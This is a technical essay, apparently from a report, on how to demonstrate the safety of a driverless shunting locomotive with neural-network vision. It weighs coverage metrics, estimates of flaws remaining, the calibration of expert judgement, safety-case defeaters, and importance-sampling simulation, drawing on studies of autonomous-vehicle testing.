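| Pairs of values | 4,750 | all |
| Triples of values | 142,500 | 40% |
| Complete combinations | 9.5 × 10¹³ | about 1 in 2 trillion |

The team can reach 100 per cent pairwise coverage after testing almost none of the full combinations of conditions. It may have tested low sun with wet rails, wet rails with dark clothing, and dark clothing with low sun, but never all three together.

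Pairwise testing still has a good record in conventional software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found that most of the failures they examined depended on one or two conditions, and none on more than six. A vision network takes in thousands of pixels at once, so there is less reason to expect its errors to depend on a few conditions that somebody has named.

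Using five values per condition is a simplification, since conditions such as fog density vary continuously. Developers of self-driving cars group situations into scenario classes, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the vehicle", and then generate individual scenarios with exact speeds and distances. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) notes that the number of classes has to be manageable, while each class usually contains infinitely many scenarios.

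Higher coverage does not always mean better tests. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, compared simulated pedestrians that moved at random on a short stretch of road with others that chose their moment to step in front of the car. When there were only a few pedestrians, the ones that chose their moment covered fewer situations but produced more of the near-collisions that the tests were meant to find. Each test ended at the first near-collision, which left less time for other situations to arise.

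### Looking inside the network

For ordinary software, engineers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. Coverage is informative because an ordinary program handles different cases in different lines. If no test has run the line that applies the emergency brake, nobody has tested emergency braking.

A neural network evaluates every term of its formula for every image, using the same lines of code whether the image shows an empty track or a person. One image can therefore run practically all the code, but code coverage does not examine the parameters, which hold what the network has learned.

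*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron here is one of the terms φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) in the network's formula, and a test covers it if its value exceeds a chosen threshold. In that study, ten randomly chosen inputs ran all the code of each network but covered at most about a third of its neurons. Neuron coverage at least distinguished small test sets from large ones. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes later refinements, such as dividing each neuron's range of values into sections and counting how many sections the tests reach.

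These measures may not help to find errors. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared many subsets of test images and found that coverage was not a good indicator of how many faults a subset revealed. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated and extended an earlier experiment in which researchers generated tests to raise coverage and then retrained the networks on them. The tests raised coverage, but the quality of the retrained networks did not rise with it.

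One likely reason is that a neuron's activity does not show whether the network's answer is right. The same neuron may respond to a signal post and to a person standing upright, so pictures of posts would cover it without testing whether the network recognises people. Counting neurons one at a time also ignores their combinations, and there are far more of these than there are combinations of the 20 conditions in the yard.

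Even a good measure of the neural network would leave out the brakes, the radio link and the operator. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neuron coverage, accuracy and the variety of test inputs give limited evidence about the safety of a whole system. The National Academies say that methods for evaluating complete systems with learned parts are largely undeveloped.

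### Does the test set resemble real operation?

A test set can include every kind of situation and still have them in the wrong proportions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure the mismatch by

D = ½ Σ |πₖ − θₖ|

where πₖ is the share of category k in the test set and θₖ is its share in real operation. D is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the two have no category in common. If a yard has snow 20 per cent of the time and the test set has it 2 per cent of the time, D is ½ (0.18 + 0.18), or 0.18.

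Nobody knows the true shares in real operation. The researchers therefore combine limited observations with a range of prior assumptions and report a range for D instead of a single value. Their worked example has 1,600 driving scenarios in 32 categories, one for each combination of five two-valued conditions. D lies between 0.001 and 0.005, and they conclude that the test set represents real operation very well.

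That conclusion looks too favourable. The researchers deliberately over-represented bad weather, night driving and heavy traffic in the test set. A direct comparison with the shares they assume for real operation, calculated from their published weights, gives a D of about 0.11. The reported values are much lower, apparently because the observations used to represent real operation have the same proportions as the test set, so the method largely compares the set with itself. The researchers do warn that the test set and the description of real operation often come from the same data, which can hide shared biases.

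Testing can also have a serious gap when D is low. Suppose the test set omits a situation that makes up 0.1 per cent of operating time. This adds only 0.001 to D. If the locomotive failed dangerously once an hour in that situation, its overall λ would be 10⁻³ per hour, a thousand times the SIL 2 limit. The team can therefore reasonably test rare, dangerous situations more often than they occur in operation, as long as it knows their true frequencies and corrects for them afterwards.

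*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) points out that methods based on predefined labels cannot detect situations that nobody has put into a category. It also describes an approach based on the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets someone must buy to get every card in a series. The analyst supposes that one more category exists, assumes how common it is, and calculates how many recorded scenarios it would take for that category to turn up. If it makes up one scenario in 10,000, about 30,000 scenarios give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The answer depends on the frequency assumed for a category that nobody has yet observed.

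European research projects are working on common measures. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes one of them, SYNERGIES, which is developing measures of coverage and representativeness for scenarios from several databases. For now, practitioners rely heavily on judgement. None of the nine practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed knew of an established way to tell when coverage or realism is sufficient. Some said they fall back on experience where the boundary is unclear, and others said that time and money influence how much they test. The sample is small and consists mostly of the researchers' contacts, but the interviewees come from six countries and most work for large manufacturers.

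### What a list of known flaws shows

Experiments and reviews also produce a list of vulnerabilities, and it is tempting to treat a short list as a sign of safety. The number found, however, depends on two things:

flaws found ≈ flaws present × chance of finding each one

A thorough search with a 90 per cent chance of finding each of a system's 11 flaws will find about ten, as will a superficial search that finds 1 per cent of the 1,000 flaws in another system. After the developers repair every flaw found, about one remains in the first system and about 990 in the second. Since nobody knows how many flaws there were to begin with, a railway cannot tell from the count alone which of the two cases it has.

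Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Applied to flaws, capture-recapture requires two teams that search the same system independently. Suppose Team A finds 20 flaws and Team B finds 15, of which ten are also on Team A's list. Team B has found half of Team A's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all flaws, which puts the total at 30. In general,

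N ≈ a × b / m

where a and b are the numbers that the teams find and m is the number they have in common. Together the two teams have found 25 different flaws, so about five remain. If they had found 14 and 13 with only two in common, they would again have 25 different flaws, but the estimated total would be 91.

The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws and 80 hard ones, and each team has a 90 per cent chance of finding each easy flaw and a 5 per cent chance of finding each hard one. Each team will find about 22 flaws, and about 16 of these will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy ones. The formula then gives a total of about 30, when the true number is 100.

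Good-Turing estimation needs only one team. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking codes in the Second World War. Suppose a team runs 10,000 tests, chosen at random from the yard's operating conditions, and sorts the failures by type. If 12 types occur exactly once, the estimated chance that the next test will show a new type of failure is 12/10,000, or 0.12 per cent.

Since the tests are random, any of the 10,000 could have come last. The last test would have shown a new type of failure only if no other test had shown that type, which is true of exactly 12 tests.

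If the yard produces one situation of this kind an hour, the locomotive would show a new type of failure about every 830 hours. Not all of these failures would be dangerous, but the locomotive would stay within the SIL 2 limit only if fewer than about one in 1,200 were. If no failure type occurs exactly once, the estimated rate of new types is zero, which is too optimistic. Even after 10,000 tests without any failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the chance of failure is about 0.03 per cent per test.

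Both methods fail against an attacker. Good-Turing estimates how often random operation will run into something new, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. An attacker who finds a flaw that random operation would trigger once in a billion hours can use it to cause harm immediately, and as often as they like. With capture-recapture, an attacker who searches differently from both teams may find the flaws that both teams were likely to miss.

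The methods also fail if the system changes. The two teams have to examine the same version, and the next test has to come from the same population as the previous 10,000. A new release may fix some flaws and introduce others that could not have appeared in either sample.

### Do flaws run out?

If developers keep repairing the flaws they find, fewer should eventually remain. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Rescorla (2005) looked for this effect using the dates when people reported vulnerabilities in several operating systems. He found no clear decline over time and concluded that any decrease in the number of remaining flaws was too small to show in the data.

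Ozment and Schechter (2006) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine*, a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. They traced vulnerabilities to the version that introduced them, so that flaws in new code could not mask a decline in reports of flaws in the original code. Those reports did become less frequent over seven and a half years, but slowly. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original code's flaws, even though many people were looking.

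The OpenBSD result is the better evidence for depletion, but it comes from one carefully maintained system. Most of the code that predated the study stayed the same, and it still made up three-fifths of the system at the end. Reports can also fall because fewer people are searching or because the remaining flaws are harder to find.

Research on automated testing helps explain why the decline is slow. A fuzzer is a program that generates huge numbers of inputs and watches for crashes. In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Böhme and Falk ran fuzzers on almost 300 programs and found that doubling the number of machines roughly halves the time needed to find the same flaws. Finding more flaws in the same time, however, requires exponentially more machines, because each additional flaw is rarer than the ones before.

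Böhme also used the Good-Turing method to decide when to stop testing. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), which he wrote with Liyanage and Wüstholz, defines residual risk as the chance that the next input would reveal an error after a run that has found none. With no errors to count, they estimate the chance that the next input will reach new code and use this as an upper limit on the risk. But modern fuzzers learn from their results by keeping inputs that reached new code and producing variations of them, so the next input does not come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. This biases the usual estimate, and the researchers looked for ways to correct it. The estimate also applies only to the inputs the fuzzer generates, which may differ greatly from those the program receives in service.

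A new search method can make it easy to find flaws that were almost impossible to find with the old one. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language from the 1990s that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, released emergency patches for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with AI models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). PHP had already been heavily examined, but earlier reviews had not led anyone to fix these flaws.

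One case does not show how much better AI tools are than earlier ones. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on a leading model in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The PHP case does show that critical flaws can remain after years of scrutiny. A railway that starts auditing its control software with such tools should expect its list of known flaws to grow, even if the software has not become worse.

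## How far can expert judgement carry a safety claim?

When tests cannot show whether a system is safe, a railway usually asks experts who know such systems well. In a design review, specialists read the drawings, the program and the test reports and look for mistakes. In a hazard workshop, a team goes through the design part by part and asks what could go wrong.

The best-known kind of workshop is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry. The team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each part of the design. When the team applies "late" to the link between the trackside cameras and the locomotive, it asks what happens if a warning about a person on the track arrives two seconds late. The team writes down possible causes, consequences and existing protection.

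Experts also give numerical estimates. An analyst might ask five experts how often the radio link will fail, then average their answers or let the group discuss the answers until they agree.

To measure agreement, analysts often use Kendall's W. Each of m experts ranks n hazards from most to least serious, and the analyst adds up the ranks each hazard receives. If S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average, then

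W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 if all the experts give the same ranking and 0 if every hazard's ranks add up to the same total. Suppose three experts rank four hazards in a yard and the totals are 4, 6, 8 and 12. The squared differences from the average total of 7.5 add up to 35, which gives a W of 420/540, or 0.78. Three people who ranked the hazards at random would score at least this high about one time in twenty, so the result is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

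Shubinsky and colleagues accept that the methods for processing expert opinions are mature, but they doubt that there are enough experts in automatic train operation (ATO). Operating experience is still limited, so it is hard to presume that anyone is competent enough. Railways also have few specialists in functional safety, so it is difficult to recruit a large enough panel and check whether its members agree. With ten experts, a value of 0.78 for Kendall's W, which measures agreement, would hardly ever arise by chance. They still want expert methods to play some part, and their own state model uses expert estimates where data are missing.

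These difficulties should ease as more automated locomotives enter service. But even a large panel that fully agrees can be wrong. W compares only rankings, so it would still be 1 if every expert put every failure rate a hundred times too low. Experts who trained at the same institute or read the same supplier's documents may well share a mistake. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined panels that had answered questions with known answers and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel performed.

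### Estimates that nobody can check

People learn to estimate well when they soon find out how wrong they were. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but an engineer who puts the dangerous failure rate λ at 10⁻⁷ per hour may never find out. Suppose the engineer follows three locomotives, each working 5,000 hours a year, for 30 years. If the true rate is 10⁻⁶, ten times the estimate, there is a 64 per cent chance that the engineer will see no dangerous failures.

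Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed research from several disciplines on when expert judgements of safety risk are valid. They conclude that experts plausibly deserve extra weight only where they understand the causes, for example when a few physical laws determine the outcome. By that standard, a brake engineer's estimate of the stopping distance on wet rails deserves more trust than anyone's estimate of how often a neural network will overlook a person.

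In one experiment, insurance underwriters judged death rates only slightly better than lay people did, although they worked with such data every day. When nobody knew the answer beforehand, the experts' advantage disappeared. The experts gave narrower ranges than lay people but were no more accurate.

An earlier review of eight other studies comparing experts with lay people found that none had measured whether the risk estimates were accurate. So the research gives little reason to believe that experts can estimate the risk of rare accidents, though it does not prove that they cannot.

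The form of the question also affects the answer. Experts who receive two pages on operator error and one paragraph on brake failure tend to base their answer mostly on operator error. They also tend to stay too close to the first number they think of. Asking them for the lowest and highest plausible values before their best estimate reduces this second tendency.

Rae and Alexander think that an expert who gives a figure for a very low failure rate is, in practice, endorsing the design and the development process. They go too far when they accept that nobody could demonstrate even the SIL 1 targets, since a fleet of 500 locomotives could demonstrate the upper limit in about six weeks. That claim fits SIL 3 and SIL 4 much better.

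### Do two teams find the same hazards?

A safety case can address only the hazards that somebody has listed. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports a rare test of such lists, made possible when the British Ministry of Defence funded two competing contractors to analyse the same requirement for land vehicle equipment. The two teams had similar experience and spent almost the same time on the related safety tasks, 344 and 350 hours. One independent auditor matched their lists halfway through the project, and a second did so at the end without having seen the first result.

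| | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on contractor 1's list | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards on contractor 2's list | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards in all | 56 | 46 |
| Total estimated by capture-recapture | 67.5 | 46.9 |

Halfway through, one contractor had found about 67 per cent of the estimated total of hazards and the other about 49 per cent. By the end they had found 85 and 88 per cent. Each missed a simple hazard that the other had listed, excessive vibration in one case and inadequate ventilation in the other.

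Part of the improvement may come from the change of auditor, since matching differently worded hazards takes judgement. The estimated total will also be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same hazards, and too high if some hazards exist in only one contractor's design.

The contractors agreed less well on how serious the hazards were. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 shared hazards. For two hazards, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Most of the discrepancies had a reasonable explanation, such as more toxic materials in one of the designs.

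Caseley and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments by the safety researcher Suokas, in which HAZOP identified 71 per cent of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. In one of his cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Industrial practice seems similar. In *PHAs at Identical Plants* (2019), the process-safety consultants Schmidt and Herbig write that HAZOP teams can reach different results for nominally identical plants. They value the method for the discipline it imposes and the record it leaves, not for its objectivity.

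A hazard workshop is therefore a good way to find problems but weak evidence that none are left. A railway can improve the list of hazards by paying for two separate teams, as the ministry did. With a neural network, a team can ask what happens if the network is late to report a person, but it cannot go through the parameters one by one to work out which might cause the delay.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

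Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that tests experts before relying on them. Each expert answers about a dozen calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which they judge the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answer will fall between the low and high values about nine times in ten. The analyst scores each expert on this and on how narrow the ranges are, then gives higher scorers more weight on the questions the study needs answered.

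Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 such studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. A statistical test at the 5 per cent level would reject the probabilities given by about three-quarters of the experts. Cooke writes in the magazine *Resources* that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status, so a railway cannot avoid the problem by choosing the most eminent people.

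To test the weights, the researchers calculated them from 80 per cent of the questions and applied them to the rest. The weighted panels scored better overall than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, but these were slightly worse at containing the true value as often as they should. That trade may suit a forecaster better than a cautious safety assessor.

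The result also depends on how the analyst combines the experts' answers. Suppose one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging the end points produces a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Pooling their probability distributions gives a range from about 0 to 11, which shows that they disagree.

Rae and Alexander found no evidence that complicated ways of combining estimates do better than a simple average. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, shows that even the simple average can fail when it combines single best guesses. Some guesses are so far off that they dominate the result, and adding more experts makes this worse. If four experts put λ at 10⁻⁷ and a fifth puts it at 10⁻⁴, the average is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, almost entirely because of the fifth expert. Cooke recommends combining the experts' probability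 distributions instead, preferably weighted by each expert's measured performance.

It is unclear whether experts who score well on calibration questions also judge very rare failures well. Bolger and Rowe, who criticise the method, argue that these experts may not do well even on the ordinary questions in a study. Cooke replies that the scores measure how well people judge their own uncertainty, and that he sees no reason why this skill should not transfer to other questions.

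The 2020 analysis supports him up to a point. For each panel, the researchers randomly shuffled the answers among its members 1,000 times. The real experts differed in skill far more than the shuffled ones, so the differences are not just noise. But every question in that test had a checkable answer. For the yard, a calibration question might be how many of 10,000 images recorded in fog the network misread. An expert who does well on such questions understands the network's ordinary errors, but may still be wrong about a failure nobody has seen.

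### Where judgement is unavoidable

A railway cannot replace experts with measurements, because measurements also require judgement. Somebody has to decide which events count as dangerous failures, which operating conditions the tests should represent and which mathematical model fits the data. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Rae and Alexander distinguish such value judgements from estimates, and technical experts have no special authority to make them.

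Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that failure-free tests justify less confidence if there is any doubt about whether the tests match real use or whether the tester noticed every failure. Usually only an expert can judge how much less.

Expert judgement worked reasonably well for Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. In the early 1990s its designers needed the computerised protection system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the safety claim could rely more on a simpler backup system. The regulators accepted the weaker figure based on the development process and an analysis of the program. Extensive tests after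 licensing supported that figure with high confidence.

The experts at Sizewell B had to judge a fairly modest claim, and testers could check it afterwards. A claim that a locomotive's λ is below 10⁻⁷ per hour is more demanding, and testers can't check it afterwards.

### What "99 per cent sure" is worth

At Sizewell B, nobody stated how confident the experts were or what should follow from their remaining doubt. Bishop and colleagues show how to include that doubt in the calculation.

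Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that an emergency braking device fails on fewer than 5 in 10,000 demands. The assessor wants a cautious figure for the chance that it will fail on the next demand. The expert has not said how bad the device could be in the remaining 1 per cent of cases, so the assessor has to assume that it would then always fail. In the other 99 per cent, the worst possibility is a failure probability of exactly 0.0005. Together these give

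0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495

An expert might be 99 per cent sure that a device fails less than once in 2,000 demands. In the worst case, the device always fails if the expert is wrong, so the assessor has to assume about one failure in 95 demands. That rate is 21 times worse than the expert's figure, and 95 per cent of it comes from the expert's 1 per cent doubt. A bolder claim about the device hardly helps, because even an expert who was 99 per cent sure that it never fails would leave the assessor with one failure in 100 demands. To justify a figure of one in 1,000, an expert would have to be 99.91 per cent sure that the device fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

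A few tests change the result greatly. One success rules out a device that always fails. After 50 successes, the least favourable remaining possibility is a device that fails about 2 per cent of the time, which would have a 36 per cent chance of passing all 50 tests. The cautious figure drops to 0.000573. Further successes bring it closer to 0.0005 but never below that, unless the expert also gives some probability to the device having no faults.

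Bishop and colleagues left open whether their method extends to failure rates per hour. The same reasoning can be applied to the locomotive, with one difference: a probability cannot exceed 1, but a rate has no such ceiling. If an expert is 99 per cent sure that λ is no higher than 10⁻⁷, the expected rate is at most

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × λₘₐₓ

where λₘₐₓ is the highest rate possible if the expert is wrong. If the locomotive could then fail once every 1,000 hours, the expected rate would be about 10⁻⁵, ten times the SIL 2 limit. If nothing limits λₘₐₓ, the expert's statement sets no limit on the expected rate either.

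Failure-free running can supply the missing limit, because a very bad locomotive would probably have failed early. If the expert is 99 per cent sure, about 4,100 failure-free hours bring the expected rate below 10⁻⁶, even on the least favourable assumptions. An expert who is 90 per cent sure needs about 44,000 hours, and one who is 50 per cent sure needs 310,000. The purely statistical test needs three million hours. These totals are far lower partly because they concern an expected rate and not confidence in a limit, but mainly because the expert's belief replaces most of the evidence that testing would otherwise have to supply. An expert who claims 99 per cent certainty when 90 would be justified therefore makes the required testing look ten times shorter than it should be, and Cooke's results suggest that many experts misjudge their certainty.

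A fixed limit on what anyone may claim is one protection against such optimism. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, describes a rule in the British nuclear industry that nobody may claim a figure below 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults, however good the argument. In the chapter's example of a two-channel system, this limit accounts for about ten-elevenths of the final failure probability. A railway that applied a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour to its locomotives could never claim SIL 2.

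### Looking for reasons the argument could fail

Experts can also contribute by looking for flaws in a safety case. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that work on the aircraft's safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who assume a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is.

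Assurance 2.0, a proposal by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is meant to counter this tendency. Developers and reviewers who use it search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. They then have to refute each defeater with evidence, change the design or the claim, or record the remaining doubt and explain why it is tolerable.

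The railway might claim that the trackside cameras will detect anyone the locomotive's cameras miss. One defeater is that heavy snow can block the view of both. The railway might answer it by running trials in snow, adding a radar sensor, or stopping driverless running when visibility falls below a set distance. Another defeater is that both sets of cameras use networks trained on the same images and therefore overlook the same people, a problem that more cameras of the same kind would not solve.

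Under this approach, experts explain how something could go wrong, which they are better placed to do than to guess a rate near 10⁻⁷. However, it does not produce a value for λ. A short list of defeaters, like a short list of flaws, may only mean that nobody looked hard, and reviewers who depend on the supplier for their next contract have a reason not to. A railway can reduce this risk by having two independent groups search for defeaters, comparing their lists as the Ministry of Defence did, and publishing the doubts that remain.

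## What can simulation show, and what must be true of the model?

A simulator can test a locomotive in more situations in a week than a yard produces in years, and nobody gets hurt when the locomotive fails. In each run, a computer picks the weather, the state of the rails and the movements of a track worker at random, then calculates whether the locomotive stops in time. Engineers repeat this many times and count the failures, a method called Monte Carlo simulation.

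If each run fails with probability p, then n runs produce np failures on average. When failures are rare, chance typically moves that number up or down by about √(np). The relative standard error, which is the typical error as a share of the estimate, is therefore about

√(np) / np = 1/√(np)

To estimate a probability of 10⁻⁶ to within 10 per cent, engineers need enough runs to expect the event 100 times, which means 10⁸ runs. If each run simulates one minute in real time, this takes 190 years on one computer, or ten weeks on a thousand.

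The same thousand computers could simulate the three million failure-free hours needed for the SIL 2 limit in 125 days. Computing power can therefore overcome the main practical objection to a statistical demonstration, but the result applies only to a simulated locomotive in a simulated yard.

Shubinsky and colleagues call the spread between simulation results a serious drawback of the Monte Carlo method. The formula shows how large the spread is, and more runs reduce it. A wrong model is a harder problem because more runs don't correct it.

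### Making failures happen more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulation runs needed by choosing conditions in which failure is likely, then correcting for that choice. Suppose the locomotive's cameras fail to detect a person when brightness is more than 4.75 standard deviations above its average. If brightness follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability of this is about 10⁻⁶.

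Instead of waiting for such glare, the analyst draws the brightness x from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, so that about half the runs fail. Each failure then counts only in proportion to how likely its brightness is in reality:

W(x) = P(x) / q(x) = exp(4.75²/2 − 4.75x)

Here P is the real distribution and q is the distribution the analyst samples from. A failure at a brightness of 4.75 counts as 0.0000126 of a failure, and one at 5.75 as about 0.0000001. The analyst adds up these weights and divides by the total number of runs, including those without a failure.

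The relative standard error is now about √(5.4/n), so 540 runs give the same 10 per cent precision as 10⁸ ordinary ones.

This works only if the analyst knows where the failures are. Suppose the cameras also fail in very poor light, when the brightness is below −4.25. This has a probability of about 1.07 × 10⁻⁵, so the true failure probability is more than eleven times the estimate. But a draw from the distribution centred on 4.75 falls below −4.25 only about once in 10¹⁹ runs. The analyst sees an estimate near 10⁻⁶ with a calculated error of about 10 per cent, and has no reason to suspect that it is too low.

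*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result. The estimate settles on the probability of the first kind of failure alone, while the error calculated from the sample will very probably look acceptable.

Statisticians would still call the method unbiased, because its average over endless repetitions is correct. The one run in 10¹⁹ that landed in the dark would count as about 46 trillion failures, which would raise the average to the correct value, but nobody will ever see that run. An estimate described as "unbiased" in a report on accelerated testing may therefore still be far from the truth.

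An analyst who knows about both kinds of failure can restore the 10 per cent precision with about 900 runs, by drawing half of them around 4.75 and half around −4.25.

Some methods search for failures automatically. The cross-entropy method shifts sampling towards failures step by step, and splitting copies the runs that come closest to failing and continues the copies. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) warns that both can underestimate the failure probability without any sign of it.

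Arief and colleagues propose training a neural network to learn the boundary of the failure region, then reporting an upper limit on the probability of failure instead of a best estimate. The limit is guaranteed only if making conditions worse never turns a failure back into a success. Brightness doesn't meet this requirement, because the cameras fail in very dim and very bright light but work in between.

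Simulation cannot reveal a failure that the simulator leaves out, no matter which runs the analyst chooses or how many. If the simulated camera lenses never mist over, for example, the estimated failure probability excludes failures caused by misted lenses.

### Accelerated tests of self-driving cars

The best-known use of this idea in driving is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). In its simulated traffic, the other cars normally behave like recorded human drivers. At selected moments, a neural network makes one nearby car more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Each crash then receives a weight, as in the brightness example.

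Dangerous moments are so rare that a network trained on all the data learned almost nothing. The researchers therefore trained it only on moments that could soon lead to a crash, and in one experiment they discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps.

The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30 per cent.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Accelerated traffic | Reduction |
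|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

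On the tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles that existed only in the computer.

For the first row, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic, and the weighted crash rates agreed with the ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the acceleration did not miss a common kind of crash. But at the crash rate they report, the ordinary tests would have contained only about 37 crashes. A kind that made up 5 per cent of crashes would have appeared about twice, too rarely to show whether the accelerated tests estimated its rate correctly.

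The comparison exposed an error in another version of the method. That version trained the network on data from its own current behaviour, and the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. Without the ordinary tests, the researchers would have been much less likely to notice the error.

The track results are harder to check because nobody can drive 25 million ordinary tests on a track. A kind of crash that occurs about once in 225 tests with accelerated traffic has an even chance of not appearing in 156 such tests. The simulated environment covered only road layout and other vehicles, not weather.

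*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) uses the same approach for independent testing. It tests Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of a test site at the University of Michigan.

The testers began with 14 basic skills, such as following another car and turning right. Each skill had between 33 and 99 test cases, and they ran every case three times. A single collision meant failing the skill. Autoware passed six of the 14. It stopped for every pedestrian at a crossing, but hit the pedestrian in 79 per cent of the cases where someone crossed elsewhere.

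The system then drove about 3,500 laps in accelerated traffic, which took 936 hours on rented cloud computers. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, about a thousand times the rate for human drivers in the area. The laps also exposed a fault that nobody had been looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, the car planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers have since fixed this fault.

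In this test, Liu and colleagues made the task easier by bypassing the cameras and other sensors and giving the driving software the true position of every object. Autoware hit pedestrians even though it had their exact locations. Poor vision could only have added to its problems, so the test is strong evidence against this system. If Autoware had passed, the test would have shown little about whether it could detect objects using its sensors. A test of this kind would leave out the least certain part of a shunting locomotive, its neural network for vision.

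The assessment also provides little evidence of how well the method measures rare failures. A system that crashes once every 330 miles hardly needs accelerated testing, because 33,000 ordinary simulated miles would be enough to measure its crash rate to within 10 per cent. For a system as good as a human driver, the same precision would take 33 million miles.

How testers choose dangerous moments matters more for such a system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the software under test as a black box, so it estimates how dangerous a manoeuvre is from a model of human driving. If the software fails in a situation that a human handles easily, the accelerated traffic will not produce that situation more often than ordinary traffic does. This is a milder form of the brightness problem, because ordinary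 traffic still produces the situation occasionally.

### The four restrictions

Shubinsky and colleagues acknowledge that developers use simulation widely. They name four restrictions on its use for automatic train operation:

1. It requires a detailed description of the system, which takes a lot of work and is hard to make clear when the architecture is complex.
2. Developing the model is expensive.
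3. Somebody has to show that the model matches the real system.
4. Every change to the system's structure or algorithms means repeating the description and the proof of the match, which in practice amounts to building a new model.

The need to describe the system is less of an obstacle than it was. The testers of Autoware connected the real software to a simulated world, so they didn't have to describe how it works inside. A railway could do the same with the locomotive's onboard software, but it would still have to model everything else, including the brakes, the radio link and the remote operator. A real operator cannot take part in millions of runs, so the simulator needs a model of how operators behave, including when they are tired or watching another locomotive.

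The cost has fallen too, at least for cars. The simulator in the October assessment is open-source, and large collections of recorded traffic are available. The testers used 11,701 recorded examples for just one skill, reacting to a car that cuts in. A railway would need comparable recordings of people and wagons in yards, and would spread the expense over fewer vehicles.

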